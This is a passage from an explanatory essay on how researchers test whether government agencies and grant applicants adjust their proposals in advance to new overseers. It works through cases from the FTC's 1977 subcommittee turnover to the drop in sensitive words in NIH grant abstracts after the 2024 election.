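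The plans may have started changing early for reasons unrelated to the new head. For example, growing enthusiasm for cycling might have changed the plans and also led the mayor to appoint her. Malani and Reif faced this problem in a study of American states that capped punitive damages, the extra sums that courts award to punish a defendant. The number of doctors in these states began rising well before the caps took effect. The doctors might have anticipated the caps, although researchers would usually take such an early rise as a sign that something else was driving both the caps and the number of doctors.

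Malani and Reif collected several kinds of evidence that the doctors anticipated the punitive damages caps. Most of the caps covered every industry, and doctors' lobbyists had concentrated on other reforms. Much of the pressure for caps came from well-publicized cases outside medicine, such as a $2.7 million award to a woman who spilled hot McDonald's coffee on herself. By contrast, some states had capped total damages specifically to help doctors, and the number of doctors in those states had been falling before the caps, as one would expect if legislators were reacting to a shortage. Income per person and government medical payments, which might also attract doctors, showed no clear change around the time of the punitive damages caps. In the four years before Pennsylvania adopted its cap in 1997, the state's two largest newspapers published 84 articles that mentioned tort reform, the general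 name for such changes to liability law.

None of this proves anticipation, and Malani and Reif say they have no test that sharply separates the two explanations. But the choice between them changes the estimated effect a lot. An estimate that ignores the early rise implies that the caps raised the number of doctors by 1.1%. If the rise was anticipation, the caps raised the number by 1.5% to 2.6% after they took effect, and by 0.9% to 1.9% in each of the two years before. Similarly, in a minimum-wage example in *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026), the estimated fall in teenage employment grows from 3.66% to 7.4% when the analysis allows for the possibility that employers reacted a year early.

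Doctors may not respond to caps so readily. *Damage Caps and the Labor Supply of Physicians* (2016) covers nine states that capped a different type of damages, those for harms such as pain and suffering, between 2002 and 2005. It reports no evidence that the total number of doctors treating patients rose.

A researcher studying a handover can look for the same kinds of evidence about when the engineers learned who the new head would be, whether their drafts changed then or earlier, and whether the mayor chose her for reasons unrelated to parking.

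### A worked example

Two agencies investigate complaints about companies. For each complaint, the staff propose either a lawsuit (counted here as activist) or a warning letter. One agency gets a new chair who openly prefers letters, and the other keeps its chair. The table gives the share of proposals that are activist in the year before the handover and the year after.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
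|---|---|---|---|
| Affected agency, all staff | 60% | 45% | −15 points |
| Affected agency, staff who stayed | 60% | 49% | −11 points |
| Comparison agency | 58% | 53% | −5 points |

The difference-in-differences estimate for the whole agency is −15 − (−5) = −10 percentage points. If the affected agency would have followed the comparison agency's trend without the change of chair, its activist share would have been 55%, and the change lowered it to 45%.

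Chance alone could produce part of this. If each percentage for the two agencies comes from 1,000 separate proposals, a 95% confidence interval runs from about −16 to −4. With 200 proposals each, it runs from about −24 to +4, which includes zero effect. More proposals would narrow the interval, but they wouldn't rule out an unrelated event that affected only one of the agencies. To address that possibility, the researcher needs more agencies and more handovers.

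The estimate also depends on the scale. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) points out that trends that are parallel on one scale are usually not parallel on another. The scale makes little difference here, because the comparison agency's share fell by about 9% of its starting value, and the same proportional fall would take the affected agency from 60% to about 55%. But suppose the comparison agency had gone from 20% to 15%. In percentage points, the estimate would still be −10. In proportional terms, the comparison agency's share would have fallen by a quarter. The same proportional fall would take the affected agency from 60% to 45% without any new chair, so the estimated effect would be zero. Using a comparison agency with a similar starting level avoids most of this problem.

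*A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (Fenaroli, 2026) shows that the true effect equals the difference-in-differences estimate, plus any anticipation already present in the "before" figure, minus any difference in the underlying trends. Suppose the affected agency's share had already dropped from 63% to 60% shortly before the handover, while the comparison agency's had not moved. If the staff were preparing for the new chair, the true effect is −10 + (−3) = −13. If the agency was already on a downward trend and would have lost another 3 points anyway, the true effect is −10 − (−3) = −7. The earlier figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Fenaroli suggests using the period between an announcement and the change itself, where there is a clear one, to judge how much anticipation is plausible.

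For the staff who stayed, the estimate is −11 − (−5) = −6 points. This assumes that long-serving staff in the comparison agency also changed by −5, which the researcher should check. Staff turnover can't explain the −6, because the same people wrote the proposals before and after. Orders from the new chair, a budget cut or a different mix of complaints could still explain it.

Changes in staff added 4 points to the agency's overall shift of 10. Those points come from the newcomers, not from the departure of unusually activist people, because the staff who left must also have averaged 60% if both the whole agency and those who stayed did. If the newcomers write a third of the proposals after the handover, their activist share must be 37%, compared with 49% for the staff who stayed. They may sincerely prefer letters, or they may be writing what they think the chair who hired them wants. In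 the latter case, part of the 4 points is anticipation too, so the 10 points can't simply be divided into 6 for anticipation and 4 for replacement.

We also can't infer from the −6 how the departed staff would have behaved if they had stayed. In *Quitting in Protest*, Cameron and de Figueiredo (2020) model civil servants who can resign to avoid carrying out policies they dislike. Those who moderately oppose the president tend to quit, while the most extreme may stay and wait for a friendlier successor. Employees who care only about their pay also stay. An agency could therefore be left with people who refuse to adjust and people who will write whatever the chair likes, and the average for those who stayed could be lower or higher than it would have been for the original staff.

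Interviews or exit surveys might help with the people who left. For the newcomers, the best evidence is probably their earlier work. If they already proposed lawsuits in only 37% of similar cases at their previous jobs, under chairs who liked lawsuits, they are unlikely to be proposing so few now just to please the new chair.

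## Evidence from Congress: new subcommittees and new chairs

The best-known attempt to detect hidden influence through a change of principal concerns the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces antitrust and consumer protection law. The FTC can bring cases without any senator's approval, but Congress sets its budget and can halt a case or a rule. In the 1970s, one small subcommittee was mainly responsible for overseeing the agency for the Senate, and almost all of its members changed at once after the 1976 election. Weingast and Moran examined the years before and after this turnover and concluded that the FTC, supposedly out of control, had been doing what the subcommittee wanted. A year later, *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (Weingast and Moran 1983) added a formal model.

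### The Federal Trade Commission and its overseers

In the 1970s the FTC sued the largest oil producers and cereal makers, investigated insurers, used-car dealers and undertakers, and tried to restrict television advertising aimed at children in a proceeding nicknamed "kid-vid". In September 1979 the Senate held hostile hearings. Over the next two years Congress stopped the children's advertising rule and the most controversial investigations, and gave itself a legislative veto over the agency. Senator John Durkin called this "shock therapy for bureaucrats". The usual interpretation was that the FTC had been out of control for years and Congress had finally noticed.

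Weingast and Moran give a different account. Senators Warren Magnuson, Philip Hart and Frank Moss, who strongly supported consumer protection, had held hearings on topics that the FTC then took up. Magnuson and Moss also worked for five years to pass a 1975 law that confirmed the agency's power to make general rules. As late as 1977, Congress was criticizing the FTC for making rules too slowly. Michael Pertschuk, who became the FTC's chairman that year, had been chief of staff of the Senate Commerce Committee and had written much of the legislation he was now responsible for enforcing.

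The subcommittee, the principal in this case, then shrank from fourteen members to six. Only two of the six, Durkin and the new chairman, Wendell Ford, had sat on it the year before, and the average length of service fell from 5.6 years to 1.7.

Weingast and Moran used ADA scores to measure what the senators wanted. Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobby group, picks a set of votes each year and publishes how often each member of Congress took its side, so a score of 100 is the most liberal possible. These scores alone correctly predicted 82% of individual senators' votes on FTC matters. That is less impressive if the votes were lopsided. If 70% of them went the same way, always guessing that side would be right 70% of the time.

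| Average ADA score | 1977 | 1979 | Change | Change beyond the Senate's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Senate | 46 | 38 | −8 | |
| Subcommittee | 57 | 26 | −31 | −23 |
| Subcommittee chairman | 50 | 32 | −18 | −10 |

The last column subtracts the change in the whole Senate, which removes any general shift to the right and any change in how hard that year's votes were for liberals. The subcommittee's change is still large after this adjustment.

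Weingast and Moran also compared the subcommittee's scores for 1964–76 with the share of FTC cases brought under different laws. When the subcommittee was more liberal, more of the cases came under the Truth in Lending Act, which makes lenders state the cost of a loan clearly. Fewer came under the older laws on labeling fur, wool and textiles, or under the Robinson-Patman Act, which protects small shops from the discounts that suppliers give to bigger rivals. The chairman's own score was related to the Truth in Lending cases in the same way. Weingast and Moran concluded that the FTC was "remarkably sensitive" to who sat on the subcommittee.

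### Did the agency move before Congress punished it?

The estimates stop in 1976, so they include no data from after the turnover. Using the earlier years, Weingast and Moran forecast that a drop of 31 points would drastically reduce the share of Truth in Lending cases, but they did not observe this reduction.

The earlier years offer a correlation from a period in which a great deal was changing. For example, Congress passed the Truth in Lending Act only in 1968, so for the first few years the FTC could not have brought a case under it, whatever the senators wanted. A statistical model can allow for that. Allowing for the other changes between 1964 and 1976, such as new leaders, new staff and the rise of the consumer movement, is harder because thirteen years of one agency's cases provide very little data.

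The fall in the scores also fits the turnover less closely than it first appears. The members changed in 1977, but the new subcommittee still scored 57 that year, well above the Senate's 46, and its score fell to 26 over the following two years. One of the four newcomers was Magnuson himself. Ford was chairman in both 1977 and 1979, so the drop in the chairman's score from 50 to 32 reflects a change in his voting record, not a change of principal.

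The real test came after 1977. If FTC staff had been tailoring their work to the subcommittee, they should have dropped their boldest cases once the senators became less supportive of them, before any hearing or sanction. Instead, staff kept pursuing the cases until Congress forced them to stop. In the street-design office, the equivalent would be the engineers sending the new head the same plans they sent the old one and having them rejected.

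Weingast and Moran answered that the FTC had many proceedings "in the pipeline" and couldn't accommodate such an abrupt change immediately. Pertschuk, a product of the old committee, may also have been unusually stubborn or shortsighted. On this account, the conflict of 1979–81 was just how a new subcommittee reversed its predecessor's policy, after which normal relations could resume.

The pipeline explanation, that the agency was still working through old cases, is plausible for antitrust suits, which can run for a decade. But it doesn't explain what the agency started after the turnover. The FTC formally proposed the children's advertising rule in 1978, more than a year after the subcommittee changed, and that proceeding did the most damage to the agency's reputation.

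A better excuse for the FTC is that its staff may not have known in early 1978 that anything had changed. The subcommittee's score was still fairly high, Magnuson was on it, and the last complaint from Congress had been that the agency was too slow. But if the staff could not yet tell what their new principal wanted, the case is also weak evidence about whether they would have adjusted to a principal whose wishes they knew.

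A deeper difficulty is that the argument takes both the quiet years before 1977 and the open conflict afterwards as signs of control. It would have counted against the argument if Congress had tried to stop the FTC and failed, or if the subcommittee had turned hostile and done nothing while the agency carried on. Neither happened, so the case is decent evidence that Congress can make the FTC stop, which is influence by veto. The turnover mostly leaves open whether the FTC had also been complying in advance.

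### The argument over congressional dominance

The view that agencies follow their committees even when nobody seems to be supervising them became known as congressional dominance. The first objections came within months, in two letters to *Regulation*, the magazine that had published the 1982 article. The magazine printed them under the heading "Congress and the FTC".

Paul Chassy, a law professor, thought ADA scores were too crude. Ford had a low score, but he had a good record on consumer protection and had firmly supported the FTC in the past. If so, the agency had one more reason not to expect trouble. Chassy attributed the fall in Robinson-Patman cases mainly to Paul Rand Dixon giving up the FTC's chairmanship, and the fall in consumer protection cases to the agency's switch from suing companies one at a time to writing rules for whole industries. If anything, he wrote, Congress was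 pressing the FTC to return to bringing more cases.

Both explanations concern the proposer, and either could account for a change in the mix of cases even if nobody at the FTC considered the Senate. Weingast and Moran's article has no within-proposer comparison to rule them out.

The second letter came from Robert Katzmann of the Brookings Institution, who had written a book about the FTC. He pointed out that the evidence left out the House of Representatives and came mostly from a single Senate subcommittee. The turnover also coincided with better-organized business lobbying, discontent with the FTC across the political spectrum and growing public doubt about regulation. Any of these could have changed both the senators' attitudes and the agency's fortunes. In explaining how the agency chose cases, Katzmann emphasized disagreements between its lawyers and economists over which ones were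 worth bringing.

Yet Katzmann, a critic who had studied the FTC closely, agreed with part of the argument and described something close to anticipatory compliance. He wrote that Congress had done little formal oversight for most of the 1970s because its committees thought the agency was performing well, and that the FTC mostly used its discretion within the limits of what it thought Congress wanted.

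In their reply, Weingast and Moran accepted that lawyers and economists shape what the FTC does, but compared this to a company building a factory. Unions and unreliable suppliers affect the design, but nobody can predict what sort of factory gets built while ignoring that the aim is profit. The professional habits of FTC staff also change slowly, so they can't easily explain why the mix of cases varied from year to year. FTC chairmen do change abruptly, though, and the reply doesn't discuss Dixon.

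They also described two ways in which Congress gets what it wants. The first is anticipation: officials who understand the system listen to constituents, as members of Congress do, and avoid angering them. The second is closer to a filter, because of all the projects that officials start, only those that satisfy the right constituents survive. Officials would then appear obedient even if they never looked ahead, since Congress would kill what it disliked. Counting the surviving cases therefore can't show which of the two is at work.

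The dispute then moved to the *Journal of Political Economy*, where the 1983 paper had appeared. Muris's *Regulatory Policymaking at the Federal Trade Commission* (1986) questioned the extent of congressional control, and Weingast and Moran replied in the same issue with *Congress and Regulatory Agency Choice* (1986). Timothy Muris had run two of the FTC's bureaus and later became its chairman. He and Howard Beales gave an account of the agency's activist years in *Achieving Change at the Federal Trade Commission* (2024), published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute. They start with the people President Nixon appointed to lead the FTC, who pursued an aggressive agenda. Encouragement from Congress was one of several things that helped these appointees, along with favorable press, two critical reports on the agency in 1969, and a Supreme Court decision that seemed to read the agency's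 powers broadly.

The dates partly support that account. The subcommittee scored well above the Senate average for most of 1966–76, so it was already liberal in the years just before 1969, when both reports attacked the FTC for doing too little. The agency became bold after its leadership changed. Weingast and Moran could reasonably answer that senators needed a few years of hearings and new laws to get the agency to act, but an agency that needs years of pressure shows little anticipatory compliance.

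The political scientist Terry Moe published the longest critique in 1987. He argued that the theory carefully described what legislators want but hardly described the agency they were supposed to control, and that it left out other powerful actors, above all the president, who appoints the commissioners. The objection applies to any agency, not only the FTC, that answers to several principals who tend to agree. Researchers who measure only one of those principals will attribute the influence of all of them to that one.

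Weingast and Moran revisited the statistics with Randall Calvert. Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran*, a set of anonymous graduate students' notes and so not a strong source, says that the original analysis had "some serious problems" and that the re-analysis redid the whole piece. The 1982 and 1983 estimates shouldn't carry much weight on their own.

Many readers were still persuaded. Shughart, Tollison and Goff (1986), in *Bureaucratic Structure and Congressional Control*, took it as established that the membership of oversight committees influences which actions agencies start. The legal scholar Crane (2015), in *Debunking Humphrey's Executor*, also concluded that the FTC depends heavily on the will of Congress. That may well be right, but it doesn't follow that the 1977 turnover demonstrated it.

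### Senate leaders and the money supply

Evidence from one agency and one turnover could mislead in either direction, so a second agency is worth examining. Kevin Grier reported in 1991 that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, let the monetary base grow faster when the leaders of its Senate oversight committee were more liberal. The monetary base is the cash in circulation plus the reserves that banks hold at the central bank. The Federal Reserve sets the monetary base without asking Congress and has unusual legal independence, so such a link would be a striking example of anticipated reactions.

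Grier's result did not hold when Chopin, Cole and Ellis (1996), in *Congressional influence on U.S. monetary policy*, extended the analysis to a longer period, or when they added the leaders of the House committee. Any correlation they found ran in the opposite direction, with more liberal committees associated with slower growth of the monetary base.

From 1959 to 1988 only four senators chaired the Banking Committee, though one of them did so twice. A researcher may have more than a hundred quarterly figures for the monetary base but only a few changes of chair to compare, and inflation rose and fell in the same decades for reasons that had little to do with who was chair. Adding one or two chairs can therefore change the result. The FTC evidence has the same problem, because the number of years in the data is a poor guide to how much independent evidence there is.

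### Ordinary seats and chairs

Another approach is to follow the members of Congress themselves. In *The power of committee chairs*, Berry and Fowler summarize two studies of what happens when a member gains a post. The first, published in 2016, was about federal spending in members' home states and districts.

Between 2007 and 2010, senators on the Appropriations Committee, which divides up much of the federal budget, got twice as much money as other senators from earmarks, which are sums that Congress sets aside for particular local projects. But Berry and Fowler found that senators who were about to join the committee were already getting just as much, and they could detect no gain from the seat itself. Political scientists had for decades taken such gaps as proof that a committee seat is valuable, but the seat seems to attract people who are good at obtaining money or care more about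 it.

They then extended this comparison to nearly all committees and nearly all federal spending, using difference-in-differences to compare the same member before and after a change in position. Ordinary seats again made little difference, even for spending in the committee's own field. For example, joining the Agriculture Committee did not bring a member's constituents more agricultural spending. The exception was the chairs of the Appropriations subcommittees, known as cardinals. Members who became cardinals got a lot more money in the area their subcommittee controls, at the expense of its ordinary members.

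The second study, *Congressional committees, legislative influence, and the hegemony of chairs* (Berry and Fowler, 2018), used three other measures of influence: how far a member's bills get, how much the member receives in campaign contributions, and how much clients pay lobbyists who used to work for that member. An ordinary committee seat had at most a small effect on these measures. When a member became a committee chair, the measures rose clearly, and the measure of bill progress stayed high for as long as the member remained chair.

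The contributions come closest to anticipatory compliance, because they often rose just before the member became chair, when the member could not yet schedule a hearing or block a bill. Berry and Fowler think that sophisticated donors were investing in a member who would soon have power. That is likely, but the member may also have been asking for more money, since parties expect members who want to become chairs to raise money for their colleagues.

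These results help in choosing which handovers to study. If chairs hold most of the power, a new chair is a better test than a reshuffle of ordinary members. The 1977 turnover, with twelve departures, may then have been a smaller event than it looked, and the most important change was probably Ford replacing Moss as chair.

But a test of anticipation needs a different design. Berry and Fowler follow the same member as the member's authority changes, whereas the handover test keeps the authority the same, changes the preferences of whoever holds it, and looks at how the people underneath respond. District spending is also weak evidence about those people, because a cardinal helps write the spending bill and can put a project into it without any agency having to guess what the cardinal wants. Legal formulas also fix a large share of federal spending, so officials could not move that money however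 much they wanted to please the new chair.

Spending data can also miss anticipation that does exist. An agency may adjust to its committee as a whole, or to the chair, and ignore a newcomer who controls one vote among thirty. The newcomer's district then gets nothing extra, even though the agency is responding to the committee. The agency may also oblige the chair by softening a regulation or dropping an investigation, neither of which appears in spending totals.

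### Contracts signed before an election

Officials' own choices are better evidence. Lee (2023), in *Electoral Turnover and Government Efficiency*, examined a choice that US agencies make many thousands of times a year, whether to invite bids for a contract or award it to a company they pick. Presidents may like the second method because it can reward firms that gave money to their party. A Congress controlled by the other party has good reason to investigate such deals. In 2020, for instance, a House committee led by Democrats reported that the Trump administration had wasted more than $500 million on ventilators from Philips, and the health department then cancelled the contract.

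Such cases should be rare if officials think ahead. Lee cites a legislator who told an earlier researcher that he had no need to threaten hearings, because "the executive already knows that the threat exists". So Lee looked at periods when the president's party controlled both chambers but might soon lose one. In these periods the hostile principal could not yet punish anyone, and only the chance of its arrival varied.

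In Lee's model, an agency weighs the benefit of rewarding a friendly firm now against the risk that the next Congress will make it abandon the contract and start again. That risk matters only if the firm charges more than the other party would tolerate. Below that price, the agency has no reason to change anything, however likely an election upset is, so the model has a flat range like those in the veto model.

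Lee measured the chance of an upset with the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people bet on elections, and matched each day's odds before the 2006, 2010 and 2018 midterm elections to the contracts signed that day. The main estimate uses about 404,000 new contracts, all large enough for the stricter purchasing rules to apply. When the chance of losing a chamber rose by 22 percentage points (one standard deviation), the share of contracts that were competitively bid rose by about 2.9 points, from a base of just over 70%.

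Several further results suggest that this was due to the expected change in Congress. The odds made no difference before the 2014 election, when the opposition already controlled the House, or in industries where few of the politically active firms were friendly to the president. The effect was largest, at about 5.5 points, where friendly firms were common and less efficient than their rivals. It appeared only in agencies whose political leanings were opposed to those of the party that might take over.

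The model fits less well where friendly firms were common and *more* efficient than their rivals. It predicts little or no response there, but the estimate was still about 3.3 points. Measurement error may explain some of this gap, since Lee had efficiency data for only three-quarters of the firms.

The timing is a bigger worry, because an agency chooses between bidding and a direct award when it begins the purchase and may not sign the contract until weeks or months later. Lee's analysis compares contracts signed on different days of the same month, but a change in the odds cannot affect a choice the agency has already made. The analysis also covers only three elections. Its statistical tests treat each of 1,135 days as separate evidence, although the odds usually change little from one day to the next, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than reported.

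It is also uncertain whether the government saved money. The initial value of contracts fell slightly, but the drop could be due to chance, and about 31% of the "competitive" contracts had a single bidder. This hardly matters for detecting anticipation, because officials who made their contracts look more respectable because they expected hostile questions next year would still be complying in advance. Lee's study is the only one here in which agencies appear to change their behavior before a new principal has done anything. It is better evidence than the FTC case because it compares agencies that had more to fear with agencies that had less.

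### What chairs get from a financial regulator

If agencies tailor their decisions to the people who can hurt them, a committee chair's request should count for more than another member's. Benjamin Kinnard tested this at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The SEC publishes its proposed rules, and anyone, including members of Congress, can comment on them. When it issues the final rule, it discusses the comments and usually cites the commenters by name.

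*Why Comment?*, a draft paper by Kinnard (2026), analyzes 255 congressional comments on 63 rules the SEC proposed from 2010 onward. The SEC cited 149 of the comments. It was no more likely to cite a comment signed by the chair of one of its oversight committees, or by members of the majority party or the president's party. But Kinnard estimates that doubling a comment's page count raised its chance of being cited by about 12 percentage points. He takes these results as a sign that the SEC responds to information rather than power.

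The finding about chairs is weaker than it sounds because chairs signed so few comments. The estimated effect of a committee chair's signature is almost exactly zero, but its standard error is about 16 percentage points. The data are therefore compatible with an effect on the chance of citation anywhere from −31 to +31 points. Kinnard found no evidence of special treatment but cannot rule it out, and the agency studied is more independent than most.

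A citation is also a mild form of attention, since the SEC can cite a comment in order to reject it, as Kinnard notes. And the comments and citations come after the agency has published its proposal, when much of the anticipation may already have happened. Suppose the SEC's staff know that the chair dislikes a certain disclosure requirement and leave it out of the draft. The chair then has no reason to comment. The comments that chairs do send would then concern matters on which the staff guessed wrong or decided not to give way, and one would expect a low response to those even from an agency that defers to its chairs most of the time.

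The proposals themselves would be more informative, and the period Kinnard studied includes a promising handover. In January 2019 Maxine Waters, a Democrat who favored stricter financial regulation, took over the House Financial Services Committee from Jeb Hensarling, a Republican who had spent years trying to loosen it. Jay Clayton chaired the SEC from before the handover until the end of 2020, under the same president. A researcher could compare the rules that the SEC began drafting before and after the handover, both on subjects where Waters and Hensarling disagreed and on subjects where they did not. Control of the whole House changed on the same day, so a shift would show the influence of the new majority as much as that of Waters. But the SEC, unlike the FTC in 1977, kept the same chairman.

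## Evidence from changes of president: agencies, officials and grant applicants

A new president becomes the principal of nearly every federal agency on the same day, and usually wants something visibly different from what the last one wanted. This gives researchers many more proposers to study than a single subcommittee does. They can also study the eleven weeks between the election and the inauguration, when everybody knows who the next principal is but that person can't yet reject anything. But a president also brings thousands of appointees, a budget and many orders, so most of the rival explanations for a change in proposers' behavior apply at the same time.

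### Agencies under Reagan, and states after close elections

Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, tracked the output of seven agencies through the late Carter and early Reagan administrations. They checked whether an agency's output changed when politicians used a tool of control on it, and found responses in all seven. Appointments were the most important tool, ahead of budgets, new laws, signals from Congress and reorganizations.

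That is good evidence that politicians influence agencies, but weak evidence of anticipation. The appointed head approves or rejects the career staff's work, so if output changes when she arrives, her orders could explain it just as well as anticipation could. Staff who were anticipating what the president himself wanted should have started changing their output earlier, after the election or the inauguration.

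One agency did change course early, but in the opposite direction from what the new president wanted. Wikisum's *Wood*, another of the anonymous student summaries, describes a 1988 article by Dan Wood on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Wood counted how often the agency measured air pollution and how often it acted against violators each month from 1977 to 1985. Reagan plainly wanted less of both, but regulatory activity jumped when he took office in January 1981. It stayed high for several months, even as he put opponents of regulation in charge, and fell only when budget cuts took effect with the new fiscal year that October. When the agency's head resigned in March 1983 amid criticism from Congress, activity immediately returned to its 1980 level and kept rising.

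The notes attribute the jump to EPA staff doing as much as they could before the cuts came. If so, the staff anticipated what the new president wanted and did the opposite. This is consistent with the veto model, which predicts tailoring where a proposal needs the principal's signature, because the White House doesn't sign each enforcement case.

Wood also showed that annual figures would have hidden all this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency brings 100 cases a month in the old president's last year, 120 a month for the first nine months under the new one, and 50 a month after that. The annual totals are 1,200, 1,230 and 600. From those totals alone, a researcher might think the agency obeyed after a slow start, and could not tell that the staff first sped up and then slowed down when the money ran out.

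Presidents change too rarely to settle much on their own, but the states offer more handovers. In *Controlling the Regulators*, Bergquist (2019) compared states where Republicans narrowly won the governorship or the legislature with states where Democrats narrowly won. The study counted the enforcement actions that state agencies reported under the federal Clean Air Act between 2000 and 2017. The results suggest that governors and legislatures both influence enforcement, though through different mechanisms. Because the elections were close, differences in public opinion are unlikely to explain these results.

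Bergquist expected governors to influence agencies mainly through staffing and legislatures mainly through money. Both routes make anticipation hard to test for, because they can change enforcement on their own. In the paper's opening example, budget cuts by North Carolina's legislature led the environment department to shed two-thirds of its staff between 2011 and 2014. The governor raised the number of employees without civil service protection from 24 to 179, and the department's director told staff to send polluters mild warning letters instead of formal notices of violation. Enforcement would have fallen even if nobody in the department had tried to guess what the governor wanted. Bergquist notes that earlier surveys of perceived influence suggest that some influence does work through anticipation, but surveys don't measure what the agencies did.

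### Officials who stay when the president changes

Most career officials keep their jobs after an election, so researchers can compare the same official's proposals under different presidents. *Personnel is Policy* (Bellodi, Morelli and colleagues, 2025) covers 35,657 federal rules from 1997 to 2023 and the 14,848 regulators in charge of them. It uses voter registration records to identify the party of 56% of the regulators. Of these, 63% were Democrats, 21% were Republicans and the rest were independents. A regulator counts as aligned when the president belongs to the same party.

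The researchers made two kinds of comparison, both of which account for conditions in the agency at the time. The first compares a rule with itself under different presidents. If a Democrat starts a rule in 2015, under Obama, and is still working on it in 2018, under Trump, the regulator is aligned with the president at first and misaligned later. The second compares rules that the same team of regulators started under different presidents.

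The table shows how much better things went when all of a rule's regulators shared the president's party than when none did.

| Outcome | Average | Difference with aligned regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the final rule comes out in a given month | 3.0% | +0.4 points |
| Length of White House review | 71 days | 7 to 8 days shorter |
| Share of public comments that oppose the rule | 36% | −3.8 points |
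| Chance of a court challenge to a major rule | 25% | −7 to −9 points |

The first row means that aligned regulators finish rules at a rate about 14% higher than unaligned ones. The court result is less certain. When Bellodi and colleagues compared the same teams under different presidents, the difference grew to 27.5 points, but the average in that smaller sample of 439 rules was only 21%, so the size of that difference is doubtful.

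Agency leaders don't seem to give much weight to political alignment when they assign work. An official with experience of the subject was about 7 percentage points more likely to be assigned a rule than one without, from a base of 0.36%, while sharing the president's party made almost no difference. Bellodi and colleagues (2026) add, in a later version of the paper, that even important rules often go to officials politically misaligned with the president.

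White House review is the closest these data come to a principal reading a proposal. A White House office checks that draft rules reflect the president's priorities, and it reviews major rules both as proposals and in final form. When Bellodi and colleagues compared reviews of the same rule, the review was 13.5 days shorter when the regulator was aligned with the president. Misaligned regulators may be worse at guessing the president's wishes, or reviewers may read a draft more suspiciously when they know who wrote it. Misaligned regulators were not clearly more likely to have a rule withdrawn during review, so the extra days rarely ended in anything like a veto.

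These officials may be resisting, by going slowly and leaving rules open to legal attack. They may have lost enthusiasm and be doing the job less well. Or they may be trying hard to anticipate a president they disagree with, which takes longer and goes wrong more often than following their own judgment. All three would slow down a rule. The best evidence for lower effort is that aligned regulators wrote more readable text when they revised the federal code. Their sentences were about 1.5 words shorter, where the average was 58 words, and easier to read by most of the usual formulas. It's hard to see how longer sentences would frustrate a president's agenda, but a nervous official might write them while trying to cover every possibility.

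In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) had earlier found something similar among procurement officers, who manage government contracts. The same officer's contracts ran further over budget and behind schedule under a president of the other party. In the 2021 version, the extra cost overrun was 8% of the mean, so if the average contract ran $100,000 over budget, one managed by an officer from the other party would run $108,000 over. They attribute this to a "morale effect". Officers chose the same kinds of contractors and contracts as before, so the extra overruns arose while they were supervising the work. That fits lower effort better than resistance, since an officer who wanted to obstruct a president could have done so through the choice of contract.

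Both studies compare officials with other officials under the same president, so neither shows that anticipation is absent. Suppose a Republican takes over and every regulator, Democrat or Republican, loosens the next draft by the same amount. All of them would be complying in advance, but every number in the table would be zero. This may be why Spenkuch and colleagues found no change in how officers chose contracts, while Lee found that agencies put more contracts out to bid when a hostile Congress looked likely. If all the officers in an agency become more cautious together, comparing them with each other would not detect the change. To detect anticipation in rulemaking, researchers would need to measure the direction of the drafts, for instance whether the same regulator proposes stricter limits under one president than under the next.

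### The November 2024 drop in grant abstracts

Researchers who apply for federal grants are also proposers. Their principal is the funding agency, which answers to the president. Donald Trump's election in 2024 brought in a new principal whose preferences were unusually clear, because his party had campaigned against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs. In October 2024, Republican staff of the Senate Commerce Committee published a list of about 700 terms that they associated with DEI in science grants.

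In a study published in *The BMJ* in December 2025, Neil Mehta and Anupam Jena looked for the effect in the abstracts of 17,701 grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. They counted words that news reports had identified as politically sensitive, such as "racism", "women" and "climate change". The abstracts contained 11.11 of these words per 1,000 in October 2024 and 5.42 in November, a fall of 51%.

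The election was on November 5, and Trump took office on January 20. So use of the words seems to have halved before he could reject any grants, which looks like anticipatory compliance by applicants.

The application schedule makes that very unlikely. According to NIH's *Standard Due Dates*, projects with applications due between late January and early May can start in September or December at the earliest. NIAID, the NIH institute for allergies and infectious diseases, says awards typically come 8 to 20 months after the due date. Researchers who received a grant in November 2024 had therefore applied by about May, and often much earlier. Even if some guessed in the spring that Trump would win, that can't explain a break between October and November, because grants awarded in the two months came from much the same rounds of applications.

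The same timetable applies to the rest of the study. An application written just after the election would have been due by early January, and its grant could have started in July 2025 at the earliest, but the study's data end in June 2025. Hardly any of the new grants could therefore have come from applications written after the election, except in AIDS research, where the process is about three months faster.

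Researchers might have edited their abstracts after the award, which is a likelier source of error than edits made between review and award. Many of them would have had to make those earlier edits within a few weeks, under officials who still worked for President Biden. In *Still funded, no longer counted*, Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared successive summaries of continuing NIH awards. Of the summaries that contained politically sensitive terms in 2024 and whose next yearly installment NIH issued before Trump's inauguration, 22.8% had changed, compared with 0.8% of the others. Xie and colleagues conclude that somebody revised these summaries after NIH had issued the money. NIH's public record doesn't keep the old text or the date of the edit, so a grant from November 2024 may now carry wording from the following spring.

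That still isn't enough to explain the drop. If 22.8% of abstracts lost every sensitive word and the words were evenly spread, the rate would fall by about 23%, less than half the observed 51%. Edits after the award should also have affected October's grants.

October's rate may have been unusually high. Mehta and Jena report that the lower rate persisted, yet the overall fall from January 2024 to June 2025 was only 25%. If the rate was still near 5.4 in June 2025, it must have been about 7.2 in January 2024, well below October's 11.1. Such a peak would occur if NIH happened to issue more grants on health inequalities that month. Overall, the November drop is poor evidence that applicants complied in advance, and more likely reflects some combination of later edits and a different mix of grants.

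NIH itself is a more likely example of anticipatory compliance. On November 8, three days after the election, it reissued a funding notice intended to promote diversity among scientists and added a statement that NIH "may not use race, ethnicity or sex" as criteria for awards. By early January, it had removed the words "to Promote Workforce Diversity" from the title of a related notice. A pseudonymous researcher called this cowardly in a blog post, *more advance compliance with anti diversity forces from the nih* (DrugMonkey, 2025).

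Both changes came before the inauguration, so no order from the new president can explain them. But three days is very quick for a government notice, so NIH staff had probably drafted the first one before they knew who would win. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious college admissions had also given them another reason to be careful. DrugMonkey suspected fear of the incoming administration but also considered the possibility that some people within NIH had always opposed the diversity programs and saw the election as a chance to act.

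### New wording, new research and explicit orders

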